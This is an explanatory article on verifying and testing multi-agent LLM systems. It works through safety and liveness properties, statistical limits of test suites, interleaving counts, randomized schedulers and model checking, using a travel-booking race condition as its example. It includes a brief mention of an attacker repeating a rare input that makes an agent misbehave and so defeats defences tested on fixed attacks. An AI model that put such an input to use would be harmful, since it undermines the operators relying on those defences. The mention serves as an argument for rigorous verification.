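# Formal verification of multi-agent systems: what guarantees over all inputs and all orders of events require

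## What does it mean to verify a multi-agent system?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Engineers apply it to hardware and to software in which many processes run at once. A multi-agent system is software of this kind, in which several agents run at the same time and affect each other. An agent is a program that chooses actions based on what it observes. Many recent systems use a language model, a neural network that produces text, to choose the actions. Some of this text consists of tool calls, which are requests that ordinary software carries out, such as to look up a record, send an email or charge a card.

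*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLM agents now work in fields including software engineering, healthcare, customer service and autonomous driving, and that many of their actions are irreversible. Its review of 38 studies, gathered in May 2026, found no system with formally grounded safety guarantees for a whole task.

Agents affect each other through messages, which can arrive late, and through shared data, such as a customer record or the list of available tools. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) divides an agent's use of shared data into three phases: the agent reads some values, generates a plan with the language model, and writes its results back. Generating the plan takes seconds to minutes, and the other agents keep working during that time.

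### A booking with an old date

Khan illustrates the danger with a travel-booking system, and two agents are enough to reproduce it. The flight agent reads the trip date from a shared record, spends several seconds drafting a booking, and books. The change agent receives a traveller's request to move the trip, writes the new date into the record, and confirms it to the traveller. Suppose the flight agent reads 14 June, and the change agent writes 21 June while the flight agent is drafting. The flight agent then books 14 June. The bad outcome is a booking made with an outdated trip date.

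The fault lies in the order of events. The flight agent used the date it had read, and the change agent did what the traveller asked, so someone who inspected either agent's actions alone would find nothing wrong.

Khan says the scenario is constructed and treats finding traces of such failures in production as an unsolved research problem. Khan did reproduce a closely related bug in a real system, ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, in which one update silently erases another. *S-Bus* (2026), which presents software for coordinating agents over shared data, defines this related failure exactly. Two agents read the same version of a record, each prepares a change, and both commit without reading again after the first commit. The flight agent's mistake differs because it overwrites nothing. It sends an outdated value to an airline, and correcting the shared record cannot retract that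 value.

Database designers have known about faults like these for decades, and Khan claims no new theory of them, but the setting has changed. A database can lock the values a transaction has read, or keep them in a snapshot, for a short and bounded time, whereas an agent may wait a minute for its language model with nothing locked.

### States, steps and runs

A proof about the two agents needs a mathematically exact description of them, called a formal model. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) describes a form of model that is still in use, consisting of a set of states, a start state, and a relation that specifies which states can follow each state.

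A state is everything that determines what the system can do next. In the booking example, it consists of the date in the record, the date the flight agent holds, the booking if there is one, each agent's progress through its work, and any request still in transit. A step leads from one state to the next, as when the change agent writes 21 June. A run is the sequence of states in one execution. The table below shows the run that goes wrong, omitting the agents' progress and the request in transit to save space.

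| Step | Date in the record | Flight agent's copy | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14 June | none | none |
| Flight agent reads the date | 14 June | 14 June | none |
| Change agent receives the request | 14 June | 14 June | none |
| Change agent writes the new date | 21 June | 14 June | none |
| Flight agent finishes its draft | 21 June | 14 June | none |
| Flight agent books | 21 June | 14 June | 14 June |
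| Change agent confirms | 21 June | 14 June | 14 June |

The formal model does not include clock time. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, notes that a microsecond or a day may pass between one state and the next; the sequence records only which came first. The seconds spent drafting therefore appear in the model only as a gap between reading and booking, during which the change agent can take steps. A slower language model makes the bad order more frequent in practice but does not affect whether it is possible, and a proof of this kind concerns only that possibility.

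An interleaving is one order in which the steps of several agents can occur. For example, "read, write, book" and "read, book, write" are two interleavings of the same steps. Pnueli leaves the choice of which agent moves next nondeterministic, meaning that it has several possible outcomes and a proof must cover them all. Lamport lists other sources of nondeterminism besides timing, including user input, component failure and random choices within an algorithm. He treats a random choice the same way as user input, as a set of possibilities without probabilities. A language model's draft may differ from one call to the next, and a formal model in this style covers what the draft could contain but does not represent how often each possibility occurs.

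Whoever writes the formal model also decides how much activity counts as a single step, and a careless decision can hide the fault one is looking for. Pnueli gives the example of a statement that replaces a value y by f(y), which one may treat as a single step, or as two, a fetch and a store, if other processes might interfere in between. Lamport works through a similar case in which a counter starts at zero and each of N processes reads it, then stores the value it read plus one. The final value is always N if reading and storing form one step, but it can be anything from 1 to N if they are separate steps. Similarly, if the flight agent reads, drafts and books in one step of the formal model, the change agent's write can never happen between the read and the booking. One could prove that model correct, and the real system would still give travellers tickets for the wrong week.

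### Safety and liveness

The requirements on a system fall into two classes, which Lamport (1977) named safety and liveness in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, for example that the flight agent never books a date that is no longer current. A liveness property is a statement that something good eventually happens, for example that the change agent eventually confirms every request it receives. Both are needed because a flight agent that never books anything satisfies the safety property.

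Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends just repeats its last state) and a property P as a set of such runs. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite sequence of states, and β for any infinite continuation. Then:

Safety: if σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β.

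Liveness: for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

So a safety violation happens at an identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the run. In the table, that point is the booking. No finite run can refute a liveness property, since the good thing may still happen later. For example, an hour without a confirmation doesn't show that the change agent has failed. If the operator requires a confirmation within ten minutes and the formal model tracks time, the requirement becomes a safety property, because the agent has failed once ten minutes pass without a confirmation.

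Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a proof technique for each class is enough. Safety proofs usually use an invariant, a condition true in every reachable state. Liveness proofs typically use a quantity that shrinks as the system advances and cannot shrink forever, and they tend to need an assumption about scheduling. Pnueli requires that no process able to move waits indefinitely, since otherwise the change agent might never get a turn.

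Some safety violations look like a lack of progress. One is deadlock, a state in which agents wait for each other and none can proceed. It would arise if the flight agent locked the trip record and waited for the traveller's calendar while the change agent had locked the calendar and was waiting for the trip record. Deadlock is a safety violation because it is a definite bad state that a finite run can reach.

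This vocabulary predates language models by decades. Robert Floyd published a method for proving sequential programs correct in 1967. In a later comment on his paper *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport credits Ed Ashcroft's 1975 work with the idea of invariance for parallel programs, and says he took the words "safety" and "liveness" from Petri nets, an older notation for concurrent processes. In 1977 Pnueli used temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", to reason about such programs. He had in mind software like operating systems, which should keep responding and never halt. In the early 1980s Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, developed model checking, which automatically searches all reachable states of a formal model for a violation of the specification. If the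 search finds one, it returns a counterexample, a run in which the violation occurs.

Researchers then applied these methods to agents. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally* (2026) describes the verification of multi-agent systems as well established before language models, and singles out alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman published in 2002. Its formulas describe what a group of agents can bring about by acting together. Work on language-model agents now uses temporal logic too. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) defines 30 temporal-logic properties for these agents, including liveness and safety properties.

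### The claim and what it needs

Let M be the formal model and Runs(M) the set of all runs that M allows. Alpern and Schneider give the condition under which a property P holds: every run of the program lies in P. For the formal model, that is

Runs(M) ⊆ P,

which logicians often abbreviate as M ⊨ P. In words: for every input, every nondeterministic choice and every interleaving allowed by M, property P holds. If r(x, c, s) is the run that results from input x, choices c and interleaving s, the same claim reads

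for all x, c and s that M allows: r(x, c, s) ∈ P.

In the booking example, P is the property that whenever the flight agent books, the date in the booking equals the date in the record at that moment. To state P as an invariant, we add a flag to the state that is set when a booking breaks this rule and is never cleared. The invariant is that the flag is not set in any reachable state. Comparing the two dates in each state would wrongly reject a correct booking if the record changed afterward. The run in the table sets the flag, so it is a counterexample. The claim is therefore false for the two agents in their current form, however many bookings succeed.

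A test result establishes only that the n runs carried out, r₁, …, rₙ, are in P. If the change agent finished before the flight agent started in all of them, the suite passes even though the fault remains. Lamport would be content with a program that does the right thing 99.99% of the time. He thinks testing can achieve this for many programs, but not for most concurrent ones, because the same input can lead to an enormous number of different runs.

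Work on language-model agents also uses "verification" for two kinds of check that are narrower than the universal claim. Dantas and colleagues check whether a single plan, a finite list of actions that an agent has produced, satisfies a safety property. The flight agent's plan would pass if checked against the record as it stood when the drafting began. The second kind of check uses a runtime monitor, a program outside the agent that checks each action and can block it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally* uses this approach to check individual messages from negotiating agents as they pass, and acknowledges that it gives up a proof over all states in return for speed. A monitor can be very useful, and one can prove properties of a system that contains one, but the monitor's own verdict applies only to the run in progress.

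A guarantee over all inputs and all orders of events requires five things. Anyone who verified concurrent programs in the 1980s would recognize four of them. The fifth, the treatment of the language model, is new.

1. A formal model. Someone has to write down the states and steps of the agents and also of their surroundings, including the traveller who changes the date twice and the message that arrives late. The claim ranges over what M allows, so an event that M omits is an event the proof does not cover.

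2. A specification, the precise statement of P. "Current" could mean the date in the record or the date the traveller last asked for. These differ from the moment the traveller sends the request until the change agent writes the new date, and a booking in that interval is correct on one reading and wrong on the other.

3. A method that covers all runs. Nobody can list infinitely many runs one at a time. A model checker gets around this by searching states, of which there may be only finitely many. The alternative is a mathematical argument that the start state satisfies an invariant and that every possible step preserves it.

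4. A treatment of the language model. If M lets the draft contain any date whatever, the property fails even with the change agent switched off, unless ordinary code checks the date when the flight agent books. If M assumes that the draft repeats the date the agent read, the proof holds only for as long as the language model copies correctly.

5. A link to the running code. Suppose the proof relies on the flight agent checking the date and booking in one step, while the actual program does it in two network calls. The change agent's write can then land between the calls, in a run that M does not contain. The classical remedy is refinement, a proof that every behaviour of the code is a behaviour the formal model allows. Khan supplies such proofs for a few small runtimes, whereas *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* leaves the derivation of formal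 models from code to future work.

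## What does a passed test suite establish?

Suppose the operator of the booking system runs 10,000 test bookings and all of them come out right. This shows that those 10,000 runs satisfy the specification. Any conclusion about the next run needs statistics, which cover only the factors that varied in the tests the way they vary in use. Two things vary in the booking system: the inputs, including any text the language model returns, and the order in which the agents act. A suite can cover a wide range of inputs and still test only one or two orders.

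### Inputs and the rule of three

Let p be the failure rate, the probability that a run in normal use goes wrong. If runs fail independently of each other, N runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. By convention, a statistician rules out every p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains solves

(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

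p ≈ 3/N.

If a system passes N independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/N at 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 3/N would still pass the whole suite about one time in twenty.

For the operator's 10,000 passes, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If the system handles a million bookings a day, up to 300 wrong bookings a day would be consistent with that bound. The true number may be zero, but the operator cannot tell from these tests. To lower the bound to one wrong booking a day, the operator would need three million passes without a failure.

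Small failure rates also add up over long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of completing 1,000 steps without an error. (An agent that notices and repairs some of its errors does better.) To finish 99% of such jobs without an error, the agent needs an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step. By the rule of three, supporting that claim takes about 300,000 error-free runs of a step.

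### What the bound assumes

The derivation multiplied N probabilities, which is valid only if the cases are independent. Test authors often write, say, 50 situations and generate 200 variants of each with different names and cities. A system that mishandles one situation will probably mishandle most of its variants, so the 10,000 passes may carry little more information than 50 would, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate near 3/50, or 6%. Running each of 50 fixed cases 200 times has the same weakness, because it measures how much the language model's randomness matters in those cases and leaves every other situation untested.

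The test cases must also occur in the same proportions as in real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make this a condition of any prediction from test data. They point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. If the booking suite contains no traveller who changes the date twice, it cannot bound the failure rate for such travellers, however many tests pass.

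An adversary breaks this assumption. The rate p is an average over ordinary requests. A sentence that makes the flight agent misbehave might appear in one ordinary request in a billion, so it adds almost nothing to p, but an attacker who has found it can send it every time. Attackers who adapt to a defence have repeatedly beaten defences that had passed a fixed set of attacks.

The operator can also break the assumption, perhaps without noticing. The 10,000 passes describe one language model with one prompt. When the provider replaces the model, or a colleague adds a line to the prompt, the system has a new p, and the old passes are evidence only to the extent that the new system resembles the old one. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same difficulty with bug fixes. A fix may introduce a new fault of any severity, and they see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program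 for a long time without a failure.

They also give a formula for arguments from a track record. If a method has succeeded in all n of its uses, and we began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). An operator who has changed the prompt ten times without trouble can therefore claim a probability of 11/12 that the eleventh change will cause none, provided it is much like the others.

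### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems need a failure rate so low that nobody can run enough tests to demonstrate it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. A computer that just meets this target fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, which is over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce a single failure.

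Butler and Finelli then look for shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from debugging, since a program usually becomes more reliable as programmers remove its bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to about 0.0008 over six recorded stages of bug removal. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of these figures and extend it. On that line, the program reaches the target after 23 bugs are removed. But by the same extrapolation, the 23rd bug would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

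Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system show the same trend. Total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Their explanation is that bugs causing frequent failures show up early, while the remaining bugs are harder to find and removing them improves reliability less.

Another shortcut is redundancy, which comes naturally to designers of multi-agent systems: three agents answer, and the majority wins. If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability

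3p² − 2p³,

which is about 3 × 10⁻¹² for p = 10⁻⁶. Everything depends on the word "independently". Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than independence predicts, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% level. Part of the reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. Three agents that call the same language model presumably have an even weaker claim to independence than programs from separate teams.

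Littlewood and Strigini put the general limit in a form that is easy to remember. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system, and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure, should believe it will last another t hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. A much stronger claim has to rest on something the observer believed before the test. For example, an observer who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before testing begins.

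Few language-model agents have to meet a target of 10⁻⁹, and testing works well for modest targets. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 passes without a failure, which is practical for many operators. Butler and Finelli show that testing is feasible even for the 10⁻⁹ target if a system rarely receives input and is quick to test. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time is 1.32 years. Agents take longer to test. At a minute per test, the same calculation gives some 400 million runs, which would take about 790 years on one machine or a little over nine months on a thousand.

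In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by the basic message of their earlier argument, but granted that cheap computing now allowed very long simulated tests. They thought the doubt would shift to whether the test harness and the oracle, the part that decides whether an answer is right, deserve trust.

### Benchmarks and repeated runs

Some agent benchmarks have since been found to have bad oracles. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, counted empty responses as successes, and that the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had too few test cases to judge answers properly. It also reports that such flaws can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

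Even a benchmark with a perfect oracle covers only a small number of tasks. Passing all 500 tasks in a benchmark puts the failure rate below about 3/500, or 0.6%, with 95% confidence, and only for tasks like those in the benchmark. At a million runs a day, a 0.6% failure rate would mean 6,000 failures a day.

Most benchmark scores also average over tasks, which hides how an agent behaves when it repeats the same task. One way to score k attempts at a task is to count it as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. Another is to count it only if all k succeed. If an agent succeeds 61% of the time on every task, the probability that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 99.95%, while the probability that all eight succeed is 2%. The first score suits a programmer who can pick the best of eight patches, but an airline needs the second because every booking has to succeed.

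Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced the stricter score with τ-bench. An agent that used GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and about a quarter of them in all eight attempts. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, the agent would have completed only about 2% of the tasks all eight times. The failures must therefore have clustered, which means the agent did some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. These results come from a 2024 language model and are weak evidence about current ones. When any agent's failures cluster, a user whose requests resemble the hard tasks sees a much higher failure rate than the average.

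### How many orders there are

Nothing so far has touched the order of events. Take n agents that each perform k steps, and suppose no agent ever waits for another. There are nk steps in all, and (nk)! ways to arrange them in a line. Most of these arrangements are impossible because they put some agent's own steps in the wrong sequence. Among the k! ways to arrange one agent's steps only one is right, so the count goes down by a factor of k! for each of the n agents:

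number of interleavings = (nk)! / (k!)^n.

For the flight agent and the change agent, with three steps each, this is 720/36 = 20. The number grows very quickly.

| Agents | Steps each | Interleavings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 184,756 |
| 3 | 10 | about 5.6 × 10¹² |
| 5 | 10 | about 4.8 × 10³¹ |

At a billion runs per second, the runs in the last row would take more than 10¹⁵ years. Locks and messages that agents must wait for reduce the count, sometimes greatly.

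In the booking example, an order is bad when the change agent writes the new date after the flight agent reads the old one but before the flight agent books. The write comes before the read in 4 of the 20 orders and after the booking in another 4, so the remaining 12 are bad.

A few tests may well miss the fault even though 60% of the orders are bad, because timing makes some orders far more frequent than others. Suppose the flight agent spends 20 seconds between reading and booking, and the traveller's change reaches the record at a random moment of the same day. The probability that the change arrives in those 20 seconds is 20/86,400, or about 1 in 4,300. A suite of 1,000 runs with realistic timing then has a 79% chance of containing no bad order. A company that handles 10,000 such bookings a day would issue about two wrong tickets a day.

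This doesn't contradict the rule of three, since 1 in 4,300 is well under the bound of 3 in 1,000. Many test scripts are worse at finding failures than runs with realistic timing. A script that waits for the flight agent to finish before it sends the change request produces the same harmless order every time, so even a million repetitions don't test the other 19 orders.

Code coverage doesn't help either. Neither agent in the example has any branches, so a single run executes every line of both and gives 100% coverage, even if no test triggers the fault.

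### Paths through a single agent

A single agent can have more execution paths than anyone could test. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, counted the paths through belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, an older rule-based design that uses no language model. The programmer writes a library of plans for the agent. Each plan specifies the event it handles, the situation in which it applies, and a list of steps, some of which raise further goals for other plans to handle. The paper's example is an agent whose goal is to get home and which has plans for going by train, bicycle and bus.

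If a plan fails, the agent tries another plan for the same goal, and this failure handling is what makes the paths multiply. Consider a goal with two plans, A and B, of one action each. Without failure handling there are two successful paths, A and B. With it there are four, because A can also fail before B succeeds, and B can fail before A succeeds. Now let each plan contain two such goals in turn, and repeat the construction once more. Winikoff and Cranefield's formulas give these counts:

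| Levels of goals | Successful paths without failure handling | Successful paths with failure handling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | about 6.33 × 10¹² |

The program in the last row contains only 62 actions. The count also excludes interleaving, since the agent pursues one goal at a time.

Failure handling makes the agent more reliable, but the extra paths it creates make the agent hard to test exhaustively. For a somewhat larger program in which each action fails 1% of the time, Winikoff and Cranefield calculate that failure handling reduces the chance of overall failure from 22% to 0.006%. A language-model agent that tries something else after a failed tool call has a similar structure, but no programmer has listed its alternatives.

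Because covering every path is very demanding, Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, repeated the analysis with a more lenient standard, which requires the tests together to take every branch of the program at least once. For the program with 62 actions, this takes 141 tests, which is practical. But Winikoff describes branch coverage as the generally accepted minimum and sees reasons to require more for agents, because what an agent does next depends on what it has already done. A plan that works as the agent's first attempt may fail after another plan has spent the money or moved the file, and a suite can take every branch without testing that combination.

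### How few steps a bug needs

Testers can reasonably reply to these enormous counts that most faults do not depend on the whole order. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) studied 105 concurrency bugs from the bug databases of MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice. For 92% of the bugs, enforcing a particular order among four or fewer memory accesses was enough to guarantee that the bug appeared. 96% of the bugs needed a particular order between only two threads, the strands of a program that run at the same time. The booking fault fits this description well, because it involves two agents and only three steps matter: the read, the write and the booking.

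If a bug depends on the order of at most four accesses, a tester can aim to cover every order within each group of up to four accesses. The number of such groups grows as a power of the program's length, while the number of complete orders grows exponentially.

One reason for caution is that the sample consists of bugs that someone found, reported and explained. A bug that needs ten steps in a particular order would be less likely to reach a bug database. Lu and colleagues also warn against drawing general conclusions from four applications.

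Gong, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about the number of threads in very different software. *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* examines 200 bugs that developers fixed between 2019 and 2023, and one or two threads were enough to trigger 98.5% of them. However, 27.5% of the bugs appear only when a hardware interrupt arrives at the wrong moment, and 45% cannot appear in the virtual machines that the main automated testing service for Linux uses, because those machines lack the necessary hardware or configuration. A test environment for agents can also lack the conditions that trigger a bug. If the simulated airline always answers at once, no test will show what the flight agent does when the answer comes late.

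Both studies examined ordinary programs, not language-model agents. Agents' faults may be similarly small, since they arise from the same reads and writes of shared data.

### Schedulers that choose the order at random

Burckhardt and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, turned the observation about small bugs into a theorem. Their test tool chooses the order of steps at random in a particular way. They define the depth d of a bug as the smallest number of ordering constraints needed to trigger it. The booking fault has depth 2 because the read must come before the write, and the write before the booking.

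The scheduler gives each thread a random priority and always lets the highest-ranked thread that can move take the next step. At d − 1 random points in the run, it drops the current thread below all the others. For a program with n threads and k steps in total (the k of this formula counts all threads together), each run finds a given bug of depth d with probability at least

1 / (n k^(d−1)).

The factor n comes from having to rank the threads suitably, and each factor k comes from having to place one of the drops at the right step.

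In the booking example, n = 2, k = 6 and d = 2, so the guarantee is 1/12 per run. The actual probability is 1/6, because the flight agent must rank first, which happens half the time, and its drop must fall between the read and the booking, which happens in two of the six possible positions. A scheduler that picked evenly among the 20 orders would do even better on this small example, with a probability of 12/20. The theorem is more useful for long runs where simple randomness fails. Suppose a bug appears only if one agent finishes all 50 of its steps before another takes its first. A scheduler that tosses a coin at every step produces this order about once in 10¹⁵ runs, while the priority scheduler produces it in about half of them.

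For five agents of ten steps each, a bug of depth 2 appears with probability at least 1/(5 × 50) = 1/250 per run. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, about 750 runs find it with 95% probability. At depth 3, which is enough to force any order among four steps, the guaranteed probability falls to 1/12,500 per run, and the tester needs about 37,500 runs. Both run counts are tiny compared with the 4.8 × 10³¹ possible orders. The method may suit agents even better than ordinary programs, because a program's threads can access memory millions of times in a run, while an agent might access shared data only a few dozen times.

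The guarantee applies to one input at a time, and it requires that the same input and order always produce the same run. A language model that returns a different draft each time violates that requirement. The tester can record the drafts and replay them, which also makes the runs fast and cheap, but the result then holds only for those drafts. If 750 runs with the recorded drafts all pass, the tester has good evidence that no order of depth 2 breaks the system on that input. A different draft may lead the flight agent to call another tool or read the record a second time, and the tester then has to begin again.

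## How can a finite check cover every order of events?

Different orders of events often lead to the same state, and what a system can do next depends only on its current state. A model checker can therefore cover every order by visiting each reachable state once and examining every possible next step, rather than trying the orders one by one.

Take the five agents of ten steps each, whose steps can interleave in about 4.8 × 10³¹ ways. At any moment each agent has completed between 0 and 10 of its steps, so it has 11 possible positions, and the five agents together have at most

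11⁵ = 161,051

combinations of positions. A laptop can go through these in seconds. Positions are only part of the state, however. Suppose the agents share one record with 10 possible values, and each agent holds either no copy of it or a copy with one of those values. The record multiplies the number of combinations by 10 and the copies multiply it by another 11⁵, which gives up to 2.6 × 10¹¹. At a million states per second, the search could take three days.

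### The search

The checker needs a start state, a rule that gives the possible next states of any state, and an invariant to test. It keeps a queue of states left to explore and a set of all states it has reached.

1. Test the invariant on the start state, then put that state in the queue and in the set.
2. Take the state at the front of the queue. List every state that one step can lead to, for each agent that can move and each outcome its step can have.
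3. Ignore the states already in the set, and test the invariant on the new ones. If one fails, stop and report the run that led to it.
4. Add the new states to the set and to the back of the queue, and return to step 2. If the queue is empty, stop.

If there are finitely many states, the search must end, because each state enters the queue only once. If it ends without finding a violation, the set contains every state of every run. It contains the start state, and whenever it contains one state of a run, it also contains the next, because the checker has listed all of that state's possible successors. This holds for any order of events and for runs of any length, including infinite ones.

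Because the queue is first-in, first-out, the checker reaches every state one step from the start before any state two steps away. No other counterexample is therefore shorter than the first one it finds. To print that counterexample, the checker has to record which state each new state came from.

TLC, the model checker for Lamport's specification language TLA+, works this way. *TLC Model Checker* describes its queue, its set of seen states and the links it keeps for tracing a state back to the start. To save memory, the set stores a hash of each state, a short number computed from it, instead of the state itself. If two different states have the same hash, TLC treats the second as already seen and skips it. With 64-bit hashes, the chance of any collision among n states is about n²/2⁶⁵. That is below one in a billion for 161,051 states but nearly 3% for a billion states, so a very large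 search that finds no errors is a little weaker than a proof.

### Searching the booking example

A state in the booking example consists of each agent's position, the date the flight agent read, and the flag that shows whether a booking was already out of date when it was made. The state doesn't need to include the date in the record, because the change agent's position determines it.

| Flight agent's progress | States |
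|---|---|
| Has not read the date | 4 |
| Has read the date | 6 |
| Has finished the draft | 6 |
| Has booked | 8 |

Before the flight agent reads, only the change agent's position varies, which gives 4 states. After it reads, its copy must show 14 June if the change agent has not yet written (2 states), but can show either date if the change agent has written (4 states). After the flight agent has booked, there are 2 states in which the change agent has not written. Each of the change agent's two later positions adds 3 states, because the booking can be for 14 June and made before the write, for 14 June and made after it, or for 21 June. The total is 24 states, and the flag is set in 2 of them.

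The shortest counterexample is the first five steps of the faulty run described earlier, ending with the booking. No shorter run is a counterexample, because the flight agent takes three steps to make a booking and the change agent takes two to set a new date.

The search saves no work in a system this small, which has 24 states and only 20 orders. But if each agent takes ten steps, with the read first, the booking last and the write as the change agent's fifth step, the same count gives 187 states and 184,756 orders.

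To repair the fault, the operator can give the record a version number that increases with every write. The flight agent stores the version number it read. Before booking, ordinary code compares that number with the current one and books only if they match. Otherwise the agent discards its copy and reads the record again. If the comparison and the booking form a single step, a new search visits 22 states and finds no violation. The two bad states are no longer reachable, and a failed comparison leads only to states the checker has already visited.

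If the comparison and the booking are separate steps, the checker finds a six-step counterexample in which the new date arrives between them. If that gap lasts 50 milliseconds, a change of date would fall within it about once in 1.7 million bookings, by the same arithmetic as for the 20-second draft. Testers would probably never see this fault, but the checker finds it as easily as the original one.

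The repair also raises a question of liveness, because a traveller who keeps changing the date could make the flight agent read it again forever. Version numbers would then grow without limit, so to keep the states finite, the formal model can record only whether the date has changed since the flight agent read it. An infinite run through finitely many states must return to some state, so the checker looks for a reachable loop in which the flight agent never books. Such a loop exists here. The flight agent reads the date and prepares a draft, the traveller changes the date, the comparison fails, and the agent reads again. This loop is a fault unless the specification assumes that travellers eventually stop changing the date.

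### When there are too many states

Each added agent or variable multiplies the number of states, a problem known as state explosion. *TLA+ Model Checking Made Symbolic* notes that TLC inevitably suffers from it, and that splitting the search over dozens of computers is only a partial remedy. Doubling the number of computers makes room for about one more yes-or-no variable. Better remedies reduce the number of states the checker has to visit.

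Partial-order reduction relies on the fact that some steps do not affect each other. When the flight agent finishes its draft and the change agent receives a request, neither touches anything the other uses, so the two steps lead to the same state in either order. The checker then needs to explore only one representative order, as Alur, Brayton and colleagues explain in *Partial-order Reduction in Symbolic State-space Exploration*. In the booking example, the 20 orders reduce to three cases, according to where the write falls relative to the read and the booking. With five agents of ten steps each, the 4.8 × 10³¹ orders reduce to 5! = 120 cases if one step of each agent touches the shared record, and to 10!/2⁵ = 113,400 if two do. The specification must not depend on the orders the checker skips. If it required the confirmation to come before the booking, the order of those two steps would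 matter again.

Symmetry can reduce the number of states to check when several agents run the same program. If it makes no difference which agent is at which step, the checker only has to track how many agents are at each step. For five agents, this leaves 3,003 combinations of positions instead of 161,051. The reduction is lost if each agent has its own priority or if the specification singles one out.

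Symbolic search uses formulas to handle whole sets of states at once. Thirty yes-or-no variables give about a billion states, and the formula "variable 1 is true" describes half of them. Many tools store such formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a compact kind of graph. Chan, Anderson and colleagues, in *Improving Efficiency of Symbolic Model Checking*, observe that the obstacle then becomes the size of the diagrams rather than the number of states. Vander Meulen and Pecheur (2011) report that BDDs have done poorly on loosely synchronized systems, whereas partial-order reduction has let checkers that visit states one at a time handle large concurrent systems. Their algorithm combines BDDs with partial-order reduction. Agents that mostly work alone and exchange an occasional message are loosely synchronized, so partial-order reduction looks like the better starting point for them.

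Abstraction leaves out detail. If the record and the copy can each hold any of 365 dates, there are 133,225 pairs of dates, but the booking rule depends only on whether the two agree, so one yes-or-no variable can replace both. The simplified formal model may allow more than the full one, but it must allow everything the full one allows so that a proof about it carries over. Suppose the simplified model of the repaired booking system omits the version numbers. The comparison can then come out either way, and the checker reports a booking with an outdated date. When the checker replays that run on the full formal model, the comparison stops the booking, so the counterexample is spurious. The checker then restores the missing detail and searches again, a loop called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. As a direction for research, Dantas and colleagues suggest using this loop for language-model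 agents, at first leaving out low-risk actions such as read-only queries.

None of these remedies works on every system, and one reason comes from complexity theory. Checking a fixed property of one agent takes time polynomial in the size of its state graph, but checking several agents running together is PSPACE-complete in the size of the components. Dantas and colleagues take this result from Orna Kupferman, Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper (2000). PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and a complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Every known algorithm for such a problem takes exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe this is unavoidable, though nobody has proved it.

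For example, a description of ten agents with 100 states each lists 1,000 states, but those states can combine in up to 10²⁰ ways. An eleventh agent adds 100 states to the description and multiplies the maximum number of combinations by 100. The result concerns the worst case, and a checker may still finish quickly if the agents rarely interact. In practice, an engineer usually finds out whether it will by running the check.

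### What a bound does to the claim

Sometimes too many states remain to check, or infinitely many, as when a message queue can grow without limit. Engineers then bound the search, and the result holds only for cases within that bound.

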